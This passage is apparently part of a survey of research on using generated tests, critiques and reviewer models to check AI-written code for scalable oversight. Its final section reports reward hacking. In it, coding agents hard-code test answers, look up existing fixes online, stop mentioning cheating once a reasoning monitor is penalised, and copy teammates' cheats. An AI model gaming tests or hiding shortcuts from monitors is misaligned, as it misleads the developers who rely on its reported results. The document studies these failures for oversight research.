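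This is probably because Pro issues require more changes. The typical Pro issue has three official tests that the unrepaired code fails, and the average is 14. On Verified, the typical number is one and the average is three. ExecCritic's test covers a single behavior, and the run ends as soon as a patch passes it. If an issue requires five changes and the test checks one, the repair model gets no feedback on the other four. An obvious next step would be to write several frozen tests per issue, although each additional test could also reject a correct patch.

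The test generator was trained only on Python, and its results in other languages were also uneven. Its fail-to-pass rate was 66.7% on Rust issues, 58.3% on C++, 26.1% on C, and 2.4% on Java. These figures measure test writing alone, and there are none for the untrained model, so it isn't clear how much the training helped in these languages. On Java, at least, the method would give a repair model almost no useful tests.

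### Letting the test change

A frozen test that is wrong stays wrong through all five revisions. In CoHarden, the method in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, one agent instead improves the test and the patch together. It writes the test first, so that the patch can't influence the initial version. In each round, a model produces up to 12 plausible but wrong variants of the current patch, and the agent tightens the test to catch variants that passed.

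With GPT-5 mini, CoHarden solved 69.4% of 433 issues, compared with 61.4% when the same agent wrote the test and the fix together in the ordinary way. Both parts of the method were necessary, since the rate fell to 62.4% without writing the test first and to 61.0% without the tightening. Tan and colleagues also ran the kind of control that ExecCritic lacks, in which an agent had the same number of rounds to refine its work but didn't use the method. That agent solved 63.8%. With Claude Opus 4.5, CoHarden solved 78.7%, and ordinary joint writing solved 70.8%.

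We can't tell from these rates whether a test should stay fixed, because ExecCritic used a different model and a slightly different set of issues. CoHarden shows that a single agent can avoid some shared mistakes if it commits to a test early enough, but its gains were small after the third round. Tan and colleagues suspect that the patch and the test gradually adapt to each other again, which freezing the test prevents.

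## Using failing tests to review a stronger model's work

CoHarden and ExecCritic use tests to improve a patch before anyone else sees it. A reviewer, either a person or a model acting for them, must still decide whether to accept the finished patch, and may be less capable than the model that wrote it. The reviewer can read the code, read a critique of it, look at a numerical score, or run a test. How much they must take on trust depends on which kind of evidence they use.

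### Critiques in plain language

OpenAI first tried written critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code that ChatGPT had written, so that the people who rate ChatGPT's answers would notice more mistakes.

Most of the training data came from bugs that contractors inserted. A contractor added a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. In one illustration, a function that should make a list of `n` separate empty lists becomes `[[]] * n`. This creates `n` references to a single list, so a change to one changes them all. The contractor also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and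 CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Without a known bug to look for, the contractors might have been unable to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique had left out. So the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve also arises when training the overseer. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

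Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, and over 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But people had already caught all of ChatGPT's own mistakes in this comparison, so the 63% figure doesn't cover the mistakes that people tend to miss.

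CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than the human reviewers did. Critiques with more claims included more real bugs and more invented ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, the critiques stayed about as thorough and had fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. This is a serious weakness for scalable oversight, because a reviewer who can't follow the code can't tell an invented bug from a real one.

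*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human rankings with test results, so nobody has to judge whether a critique is true. Its method, CTRL, trains a critic that reads a problem and a program, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A separate coder revises the program using the critique. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares several critiques of the same program.

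The table shows the results on CodeContests, with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B as the coder. The last two columns are shares of all programs.

| Feedback to the coder | Pass@1 (%) | Wrong programs fixed (%) | Correct programs broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – | – |
| Test results | 9.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Critique by the untrained model | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Critique by the untrained model, using test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
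| Critique by CTRL, without test results | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

Test results alone helped little, as did critiques from an untrained critic, but critiques based on test results helped much more. Test results show that a program is wrong but not why, and an untrained critic's explanation is often mistaken. After training, the critic helped as much without running any tests.

CTRL rewards critiques for usefulness rather than accuracy, so a critique with the wrong diagnosis earns full credit if the coder repairs the program anyway. The critic can also succeed by describing a new solution. There is some evidence that it does this. Programs revised with CTRL's critiques had an average similarity of 0.31 to the originals, compared with 0.48 for programs revised with the untrained model's critiques. A fresh start may be the right advice for a program built on the wrong idea, but the critic is then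 acting as a second coder as well as a reviewer.

Xie and colleagues also paired the CTRL critic with GPT-4o, a stronger coder, and describe the result as evidence for scalable oversight. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's pass@1 rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one critique and 25.5% after five. Five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques left it at 20.6%. On LiveCodeBench, one CTRL critique raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.1 points, while one from the untrained Qwen model raised it by 3.0. The evidence that a weaker critic can help a stronger coder therefore depends heavily on CodeContests.

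A critic trained on one coder's mistakes may also miss the mistakes of a better coder. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains the critic on the programs its coder is currently writing, so that the critic learns to recognize new mistakes as the coder improves. This critic gives each program a score between 0 and 1 and a written critique.

### What a runnable test adds and leaves out

One of CriticGPT's critiques concerns a function that should open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. The function checks whether a file's full path starts with the text "/safedir". According to the critique, users could get around this check with similarly named folders or symbolic links (entries that point to a file elsewhere), and a different library function would be safer.

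The warning is correct, but a person who can't read Python has to take it on trust. A failing test could call the function with the path `/safedir-old/notes.txt` and check that the function refuses to open the file. The function would open it, and anyone could see that the file is outside the permitted folder.

Unlike the critique, the test doesn't cover symbolic links, identify the faulty line or suggest a repair. A coder could pass it by blocking only that folder name. A critique can also raise problems that are hard to test for, such as a confusing design.

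A test can also be wrong, because a model that would invent a bug in a critique can just as easily write a wrong expected output. But the disagreement is then about what the program should do with one input, which a reviewer can sometimes settle from the task description without reading the code.

A numerical score gives the reviewer even less to check, and it seems to be less accurate than tests. Prasad and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B write ten programs for each of 158 HumanEval+ problems and compared ways of choosing one. A single program was correct 81.6% of the time. Choosing with a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 83.5%, and choosing with UTGen's tests raised it to 88.0%. Choosing with tests that the untrained model wrote without seeing the programs raised it to 85.4%. UTGen's lead over the reward model is only seven problems, but its tests also did better on MBPP+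 and with programs from Llama 3 8B.

People also need to understand the test. Deljouyi, Koohestani and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhancing the Understandability of Generated Unit Tests*, used a language model to make EvoSuite's tests easier to understand. (Their system, UTGen, is unrelated to Prasad and colleagues' system of the same name.) In an experiment with 32 people, those given the clearer tests fixed up to 33% more bugs than those given ordinary EvoSuite tests. The participants could already program, so the experiment doesn't show how well tests help people who can't.

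### Smaller test generators and larger coders

A test generator can help a coder larger than itself. Prasad and colleagues report that feedback from their trained Qwen2.5 32B test generator improved GPT-4o's debugging by 13.8%. HarnessLLM's 4-billion-parameter model helped choose among programs from a coder eight times its size.

After training, though, the Qwen model wrote complete failing tests about as often as GPT-4o did, so it was not really the weaker model at this task. The result shows that training can make a small model as good as a larger one at writing failing tests, which would be useful for oversight because a reviewer doesn't have to match the coder at everything. It doesn't show that a reviewer that is worse at finding bugs can still help.

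Newer coding models may also gain less from generated tests. When Bansal and colleagues gave recent models a generated test, the models repaired fewer programs on average than without one. Tests from another model may be more useful for judging a strong coding model's work than for guiding its repairs.

### Patches with something missing

The experiments with HarnessLLM and GPT-4o used short programs. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether older or smaller models can review GPT-5.4's patches for real software projects. Its main set contains 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to solve SWE-bench issues from ten Python projects. Official tests showed that 101 were defective. Of these, 76 left out required behavior, nine broke something that had worked before, and 16 made no change to the code. The failure rate may be high partly because the set-up limited the agent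 to 12 steps.

Omissions are hard to spot because a patch shows only what the agent changed. In one Django issue, the `isnull` database lookup was supposed to reject any value other than `True` or `False`. GPT-5.4's patch raises an error if the value is `not in (True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patched code still accepts 1. The patch changes the right part of the code and comes with a new test, so it looks complete. When Llama 3.1 8B saw only the issue and the patch, it voted to accept the patch all five times.

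The agent's own test would have exposed the bug, because it checks that the value 1 causes an error. But the agent never got the test to run because of problems with the testing set-up, and it submitted the patch anyway. A reviewer who could run that test could have found the mistake without knowing how Python compares 1 with `True`.

Guo and colleagues measure a reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of defective patches it rejects, and its over-rejection rate, which is the share of good patches it rejects. The two rates have to be read together because a reviewer that rejects everything scores 100% on both. Reviewers could also answer "uncertain". The six reviewers ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 235B and GPT-4.1, and each voted five times on every patch.

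Reviewers given only the patch accepted nearly everything. Llama accepted all nine omissions in the 32 attempts that Guo and colleagues used to design the study, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the defects. Even with a full record of the agent's work, Qwen2.5 32B caught only 17% of omissions.

The researchers then organized the evidence into notes that listed the changed code, the issue's requirements and any work that might be missing. Nobody checked whether the notes were right. The notes made reviewers more likely to reject patches, whether good or defective. On the 32 design attempts, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the good patches.

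A correct hint is far more useful. Guo and colleagues took 15 correct patches and deleted one branch of the logic from each. With the ordinary notes, Llama caught 7% of these omissions and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. Both caught all 15 when the notes named the missing piece. Even a small model can therefore confirm an omission that the notes point out, but finding one without that help is harder.

### Reviewing with the official test results

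Guo and colleagues next told the reviewers whether each patch had passed the official tests. They tried two ways of presenting the results, chose one for each reviewer using the 32 design attempts, and tested that choice on the other 122.

| Reviewer | Unchecked notes, defects caught (%) | Unchecked notes, good patches rejected (%) | Official results, defects caught (%) | Official results, good patches rejected (%) |
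|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 75 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69 | 66 | 96 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43 | 44 | 91 | 47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51 | 41 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28 | 19 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 62 | 100 | 0 |

Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 made no errors on the 122 attempts. Larger reviewers weren't consistently better.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the reviewers saw the results of the same official tests that determined which patches counted as defective. A one-line program that rejected every patch that failed the tests would have scored perfectly. Guo and colleagues therefore present the result as an upper bound. The result shows that most of the reviewers could follow a decisive test result even when a patch looked convincing.

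Some of the models still misread the results. Qwen2.5 72B rejected nearly half of the good patches. The researchers examined 198 of these wrongful rejections and found that 173 contradicted evidence the model had quoted. In one, the model wrote that the official tests had failed, then quoted two lines showing that they had passed. Llama made the same mistake in all five votes on a correct patch for a PHP project. The issue described the original failure at length, and Llama seems to have confused that description with the test result. Guo and colleagues conclude that a program should act on clear test results directly, without asking a small model to interpret them.

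### Reviewing with generated tests

Nobody has the official tests when reviewing a new patch. Guo and colleagues therefore built a review procedure that works without them:

1. It rejects a submission that doesn't change the code.
2. It rejects a patch if static analysis, which examines code without running it, finds an error that the patch introduced. One patch, for example, used a name that it had never defined.
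3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the issue and the patch and writes a test. As in ExecCritic, the test must first fail on the unpatched code. The procedure then accepts the patch if it passes the test and rejects it if it fails.
4. If there is no usable test, Llama 3.1 8B reviews the available evidence and votes.

On 121 of the attempts held back for testing, the procedure caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the good patches. On 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it caught 80% and rejected 67%.

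The first three steps settled 36 attempts. The other 85 went to the last step, where Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections. For these attempts, Llama had no decisive check, only the kind of unverified evidence that had made reviewers too suspicious before. It was also easily misled by irrelevant errors. During the design stage, an execution error unrelated to the patches led it to reject four out of five correct ones.

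The procedure's verdicts were almost useless. About 74% of the 121 attempts were defective, and the reported rates imply that about 76% of the rejected ones were, so a rejection barely changed the chance that an attempt was defective. Acceptance was no more informative, since only about four of the 19 accepted patches were good.

The generated tests contributed few of the false rejections, but the figures imply that they decided only about 21 of the 121 attempts. Of the patches that passed a generated test, 30% were good, which is about the same rate as among all submissions that changed any code, so passing was no evidence that a patch was correct. Failing was somewhat informative, since 82% of the patches that failed a generated test were defective, but that figure rests on only about 11 cases.

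Some generated tests checked less or more than the issue required. For one Django issue, the test failed on the original code and passed on GPT-5.4's patch, but it covered only part of the requirements, and the patch failed the official tests. For another, the test was stricter than the issue required, and the developers' fix failed it.

If the procedure answered "uncertain" instead of using Llama's vote, it would avoid most of its false rejections, rejecting only about two of the 32 good patches. But it would catch only about 27% of the defects, and more than half of those would be submissions with no code. The tests would need to cover far more patches before they could replace the final reviewer.

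Guo and colleagues worried that a test generator that reads the patch might write a test to suit it. They found no test in the design set that passed on the agent's patch but failed on the reference patch, and tests written without seeing the patch worked less well. Tests also improved in Code-A1 and FixAudit when the test generator could read the code. Gemini tested GPT-5.4's patches rather than its own, which may have reduced the shared misreadings that Tan and colleagues found when a single agent wrote both the patch and the test.

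A stronger reviewer with access to tools did somewhat better. Guo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 search the repository and run commands on random samples of 40 GPT-5.4 attempts and 20 Gemini attempts. It reached a decision on about half of them. Of its decisions, 36% were wrong on the GPT-5.4 sample and 11% on the Gemini sample, compared with 46% and 33% for the review procedure. But GPT-4.1 processed at least 58 times as much text as the review procedure. It also ran less than one command per patch on average, so the experiment gives little evidence about a reviewer that tests each patch thoroughly.

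### Finding a bug without a hint

A reviewer of a patch knows which lines have changed. *Beyond QASecClaw* (Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen, 2026) tested a model without that information. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B received all 20 source files of a Java library for reading command-line options and was asked to propose tests, with no warning of a bug and no indication of where to look. The experiment used three known bugs, each with a faulty and a fixed version of the library. A test isolates the bug if it fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one.

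None of the generated tests gave different results on the two versions. Of the 153 that ran under the more forgiving of two parsers, 129 passed on both versions and 24 failed on both. A failure on both usually means that the test is wrong, or at least unrelated to the bug.

This is weak evidence about models in general. The model is small, there were only three bugs, and the testing setup couldn't reach the code that contained one of them. A set of 180 tests written without a language model also found no bugs. Still, the result shows that the task was much easier in most of the earlier experiments, where the model was given one short program and was often told that it was faulty.

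Al Mamun and colleagues also tested whether the model could use evidence it had not produced itself. They took 20 small programs that crash on certain inputs and gave the model a report from a formal verification tool for each. The report contained a counterexample, an input that makes the program crash, which works like a failing test. The researchers had confirmed each counterexample by running it. The model had to decide whether the report was valid evidence about the program, and it rejected between 70% and 100% of the valid reports. Its explanations suggest that it confused whether the report was valid with whether the program was correct. It rejected reports because the program had a bug, which was what the reports were meant to show.

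More reviewers and more feedback didn't fix this kind of mistake. In another experiment, the model used the verification tool's evidence to judge eight warnings about possible crashes, four of them real. Over three runs, a single reviewer dismissed real warnings 11 times out of 12, and a panel of five did exactly the same. In a third experiment, on 32 verification tasks, the tool's raw output raised the model's average number of correct verdicts from 12.7 to 22, but also raised the number of wrong ones from one to seven. The tool combined with an automatic check of its counterexamples gave 26 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, and left six tasks open. These results, like the misreadings by Llama and Qwen2.5 72B, suggest that a small model shouldn't be able to overrule a decisive check.

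### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI uses a model to review every pull request (a proposed change to a repository) inside the company. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two coding models.

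CriticGPT had access to only a short piece of code. The new reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. OpenAI found that this access helped a GPT-5 model catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and that training the model specifically for code review improved the results further. The reviewer reports its findings as comments for the code's author to consider.

OpenAI chose to favor precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, over recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports. Its reasoning is that developers ignore or switch off a tool that wastes their time. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment is correct, $S$ what a correct comment saves, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the damage that a false alarm does. A comment is worth making when

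$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0$$

Suppose a real bug report saves an hour, any report takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes ten minutes more. If the report has probability $p$ of being right, its value in minutes is $60p - 5 - 10(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above about 21%. A report about a typo that saves only five minutes can't have positive value, even if it is certain to be right. Attaching a failing test to a report would help mainly by making the report quicker to check.

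Precision also depends on what share of changes are faulty. If the procedure by Guo and colleagues kept the same catch and over-rejection rates in a project where only 10% of changes were faulty, it would correctly reject 7.6% of all changes and wrongly reject 59.4%. Only about one rejection in nine would be right, and given the costs in the example, its reports would do more harm than good.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, automated checks used during training can be oversensitive, because a false alarm doesn't waste a developer's time, and can use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to work out what the author intended from incomplete requirements. OpenAI therefore trains its reviewer separately from the checks it uses to train coders. Most of the methods that use hidden tests and reference solutions as rewards differ from a deployed reviewer in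 the same way, because the reviewer has neither.

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change. These figures suggest that many comments are useful, but they don't measure accuracy directly, since an author can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. They also don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

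Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take less computation than writing it. A reviewer limited to a small fraction of the computation used to write the code still found a large share of the serious problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. However, as they reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test also left out any problem the earlier reviewer had missed.

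The coder and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so this isn't a case of a weaker model supervising a stronger one. The two should improve together, but they may also share blind spots, and the coder could learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer. OpenAI can't measure this directly, so it compares how often the reviewer finds useful problems in human-written and model-written code. So far the rates have been similar. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may come to treat a review that finds nothing as a guarantee that the code is safe.

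## What passing the tests does not establish

Passing a set of tests, like a review that finds nothing, is weak evidence that a program works, because the program can still fail on an input the tests don't include. If a bug affects one input in a thousand, a hundred random tests would all miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take roughly 3,000 tests. A test generator can do better by choosing its inputs deliberately, but it can still miss the inputs that trigger the bug.

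### Stronger tests for the same programs

Many wrong programs pass the existing tests for programming contests. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. In CodeContests, 46% of the passing programs use a correct method that is too slow for the contest's own tests. ATGen trained partly on APPS problems and CURE on CodeContests, so weak tests may have affected both.

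He and colleagues then built HardTests, a collection of 26,600 problems with stronger tests. For each problem, GPT-4o writes ten small inputs and several programs that generate larger ones. Some programs produce random inputs. For others, GPT-4o first describes a few flawed solutions, then writes a generator for inputs that would make them fail. For example, one task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is fast on random trees, which tend to be shallow, but far too slow when the tree is one long chain. He and colleagues run up to eight human-written solutions to compute the expected outputs, and accept the outputs if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

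HardTests used the contest sites' official tests and verdicts to determine which programs were correct. The table covers the harder problems and compares the HardTests tests with those in TACO, the collection that the TCS and UTRL experiments used for scoring.

| Author of the programs | Passing programs that are correct, TACO (%) | Passing programs that are correct, HardTests (%) | Correct programs that pass, TACO (%) | Correct programs that pass, HardTests (%) |
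|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 17.8 | 55.9 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 34.1 | 59.7 | 84.5 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 63.3 | 82.4 | 74.8 | 96.4 |
| People | 62.2 | 64.2 | 73.8 | 89.4 |

More than four in five of the 7B model's programs that passed the TACO tests were wrong, as were more than two in five of those that passed HardTests. Most of the improvement came from the generator programs. When the tests used only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, 8% of the passing programs were correct.

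A program that passes the same TACO tests is much more likely to be correct if GPT-4o wrote it than if the 7B model did, partly because GPT-4o writes correct programs more often. Suppose a set of tests passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If half of a coder's programs are correct, 90% of those that pass are correct. If 5% are correct, only 32% of those that pass are. Passing is therefore least reliable as a sign of correctness on tasks at the edge of a coder's ability, where people also most need help checking the work.

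Weak tests also make poor rewards. He et al. trained Qwen3 4B on about 5,000 problems, once with the TACO tests and once with HardTests, and evaluated it on 105 new problems. Its pass@1 went from 38.5% to 37.0% with TACO and to 39.4% with HardTests, a gap of only two or three problems between the two versions. The gap was clearer in the chance of at least one correct program in ten attempts, which rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO and to 64.8% with HardTests.

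### Wrong patches that passed the official tests

Tests for real software projects have the same weakness. *What's in a Benchmark* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches written by an early agent built on GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests.

The largest recent audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), collected 11,041 patches that 30 leading agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that passed the official tests. It then used a language model to strengthen those tests. The model wrote tests for code near the fix that the official tests never ran. It also wrote wrong patches that passed every existing test, and then wrote new tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

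One issue is a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, because that program's settings accept only text. The official test uses a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches fail the new test, which uses a password that isn't text. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords, so a developer could reasonably argue that some of these patches fulfilled it.

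The best objection to the audits is that a stricter test can reject correct patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that Yu and colleagues found 53 of 500 tasks where a new test depended on details of the developers' own fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before counting, but some problems remained. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) describes a recheck of 90 Django patches labeled with the strengthened tests. Eight patches labeled wrong were correct, and seven of those had failed because the test checked something like a helper's name or the wording of a message. Three patches labeled correct were wrong, each on an input that no test tried. The 19.8% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

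Sometimes nobody can say which behavior is right. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, which covered 877 passing patches. Running all of the developers' tests, instead of only the selected ones, showed that 68 were wrong. Generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. The auditors inspected 77 of these, judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. More tests would not have settled those 51, because the issues didn't say what should happen.

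Passing generated tests is even weaker evidence. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote patches for 449 issues, and e-Otter++ wrote the tests. Of the patches that passed these tests, 21.8% of Claude's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the official evaluation. After the models revised their patches using the generated tests, 22 more patches from each model passed those tests, but the number of passing patches that were correct rose by only eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o.

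A patch can also be correct and still not be good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others were badly written. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

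Moving to a harder benchmark doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests check for details that the task never mentions, while others check too little. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The unstated requirements may partly explain ExecCritic's poor results on SWE-bench Pro, because a test written from the issue can't check a requirement that the issue leaves out.

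Careful reviewers can fix much of this, but it takes many hours. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on suspect tasks and set aside 73, including 32 with insufficient tests. A task's instructions had to state any behavior that the developers' fix had added and the hidden tests checked. When the engineers rewrote a task's instructions, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve it from the new instructions and pass the hidden tests. This check catches unfair tests, but it can't show that the tests are thorough.

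### Training where nobody has the answers

HardTests needed human-written solutions to compute its expected outputs. Most of the training methods also rely on material that someone already trusts:

| Trusted material used in training | Methods |
|---|---|
| A reference solution for each problem | UTGen, SCALF, TCS, HarnessLLM, UTRL, Code-A1 |
| Official or hidden tests | CURE, CTRL |
| Reference solutions and hidden tests | FixAudit |
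| Official tests, the developers' fix, and patches already sorted into correct and wrong | ExecCritic |
| Bugs that people inserted, and human rankings of critiques | CriticGPT |

Most of these models need the material only during training, so the usual reply is that a model can learn on solved problems and then review unsolved ones. That is reasonable when the new problems resemble the old ones. For work that no person can do or check, there would be no solved examples of the same difficulty, and these experiments don't show how well the skill would carry over to such work.

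What remains is agreement among the model's own attempts. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, trained a single model to write both programs and tests without any trusted solutions or tests. For each problem, the model writes several of each and runs every program on every test. A selection rule, such as the one in CodeT, then picks a group of programs that agree with one another and with the tests. Programs in the group earn 1 and the rest earn 0. For a test $t$, the method draws a program $s$ from the group, makes many slightly altered copies of it, and gives the reward

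$$R(t) = \mathbb{1}[\,s \text{ passes } t\,] + \lambda \cdot (\text{share of altered copies that fail } t)$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, so that the model first learns to write valid tests and then more demanding ones. A test that doesn't run loses a point. The second term matters because one model plays both roles with no outside check, so collusion would be a real danger. A trivial test that every program passes earns nothing from that term.

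In this form, ZeroCoder improved Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's code writing by 14.5% and its test writing by 15.6% relative to the untrained model. Fan and colleagues found that a fixed selection rule becomes less reliable as the model changes, which they call selector drift. Readjusting the rule using just ten problems with known answers raised the gains to 21.6% and 24.3%, close to the gains from having trusted answers for every problem.

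Agreement still can't correct a shared misreading, and the reward can reinforce one. Suppose the model misreads "the next palindrome above" as "at or above" in most of its programs, so they return 121 for the input 121. The chosen program $s$ then passes the test "121 gives 121". If one of the altered copies happens to search strictly above the input, it is correct but fails the test, and that failure increases the test's reward.

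*CoSPlay* (2026) uses similar signals without training anything. A model writes programs and tests for a new problem, then improves each using the results of running them together. CoSPlay estimates a test's reliability from the number of programs that pass it. This is convenient for contest problems, but it depends on the same assumption that agreement tends to mean correctness.

### Coders that satisfy the test and miss the purpose

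So far, the wrong programs have mostly come from honest mistakes. A coder rewarded for passing tests, or able to rerun them without limit, may also find ways to pass them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between passing tests and doing the task on 30 programming projects, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Coding agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query.

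Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. On projects under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points. On projects over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, which means a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. In the most blatant case, an agent told to write a compiler wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognized the test inputs and looked up the answers.

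Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent may build two features correctly but fail to make them work together simply because that is hard, and the developer sees the same passing report as with reward hacking. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits the idea that difficulty explains some of the gap, although no model's gap disappeared.

Training can make deliberate shortcuts more common. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, studied a coding model trained to fix software issues and rewarded for passing tests. In 4.3% of attempts, the model looked for an existing solution, for instance by finding the original fix online. These attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so the reward favored looking up the answer.

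The team then added a monitor that reads the record of commands, file edits and network access, and lowers the reward for suspicious steps. Researchers updated its list of suspicious patterns as new tricks appeared. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

| Training | Passed without a flagged shortcut (%) | Passed with one (%) | All passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.2 | 28.6 | 68.8 |
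| Tests and monitor | 60.5 | 0.6 | 61.1 |

The last column is the sum of the other two. The model trained without the monitor scores almost eight points higher on passes alone, but it solved far fewer issues legitimately.

The monitor used in training also produced these scores, so the 0.6% excludes any shortcut it doesn't detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning. When the monitor's judgments became part of the reward, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it there. A monitor that records commands and network access should be harder to fool in this way, because the model has to act to cheat.

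The Qwen team concludes more broadly that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. Tests capture only part of what people want, and the more a model optimizes for passing them, the more it exploits what they leave out. The team therefore argues that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as models advance. Its experiment compares training with and without a monitor, so it supports monitoring more directly than constant updating. SpecBench also complicates the claim, because stronger models had smaller gaps there on the same visible tests. However, those models hadn't trained on SpecBench's tests, and training pressure is central to the team's argument.

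Some countermeasures are simple engineering. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuilds the agent's program from its source code and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the score. Where the official tests are public, it also grades the program on altered versions with different answers, so a program with the published answers hard-coded would fail. The frozen tests in ExecCritic and the held-back tests in SpecBench serve a similar purpose.

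Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could report it. When agents worked alone, 7% of one model's agents cheated. In teams whose shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

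Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, because they had learned a working method from it. Warnings from honest agents helped more. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second.

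The wording of the instructions also mattered. When they said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. When they left that out, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. The choice of model mattered at least as much. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

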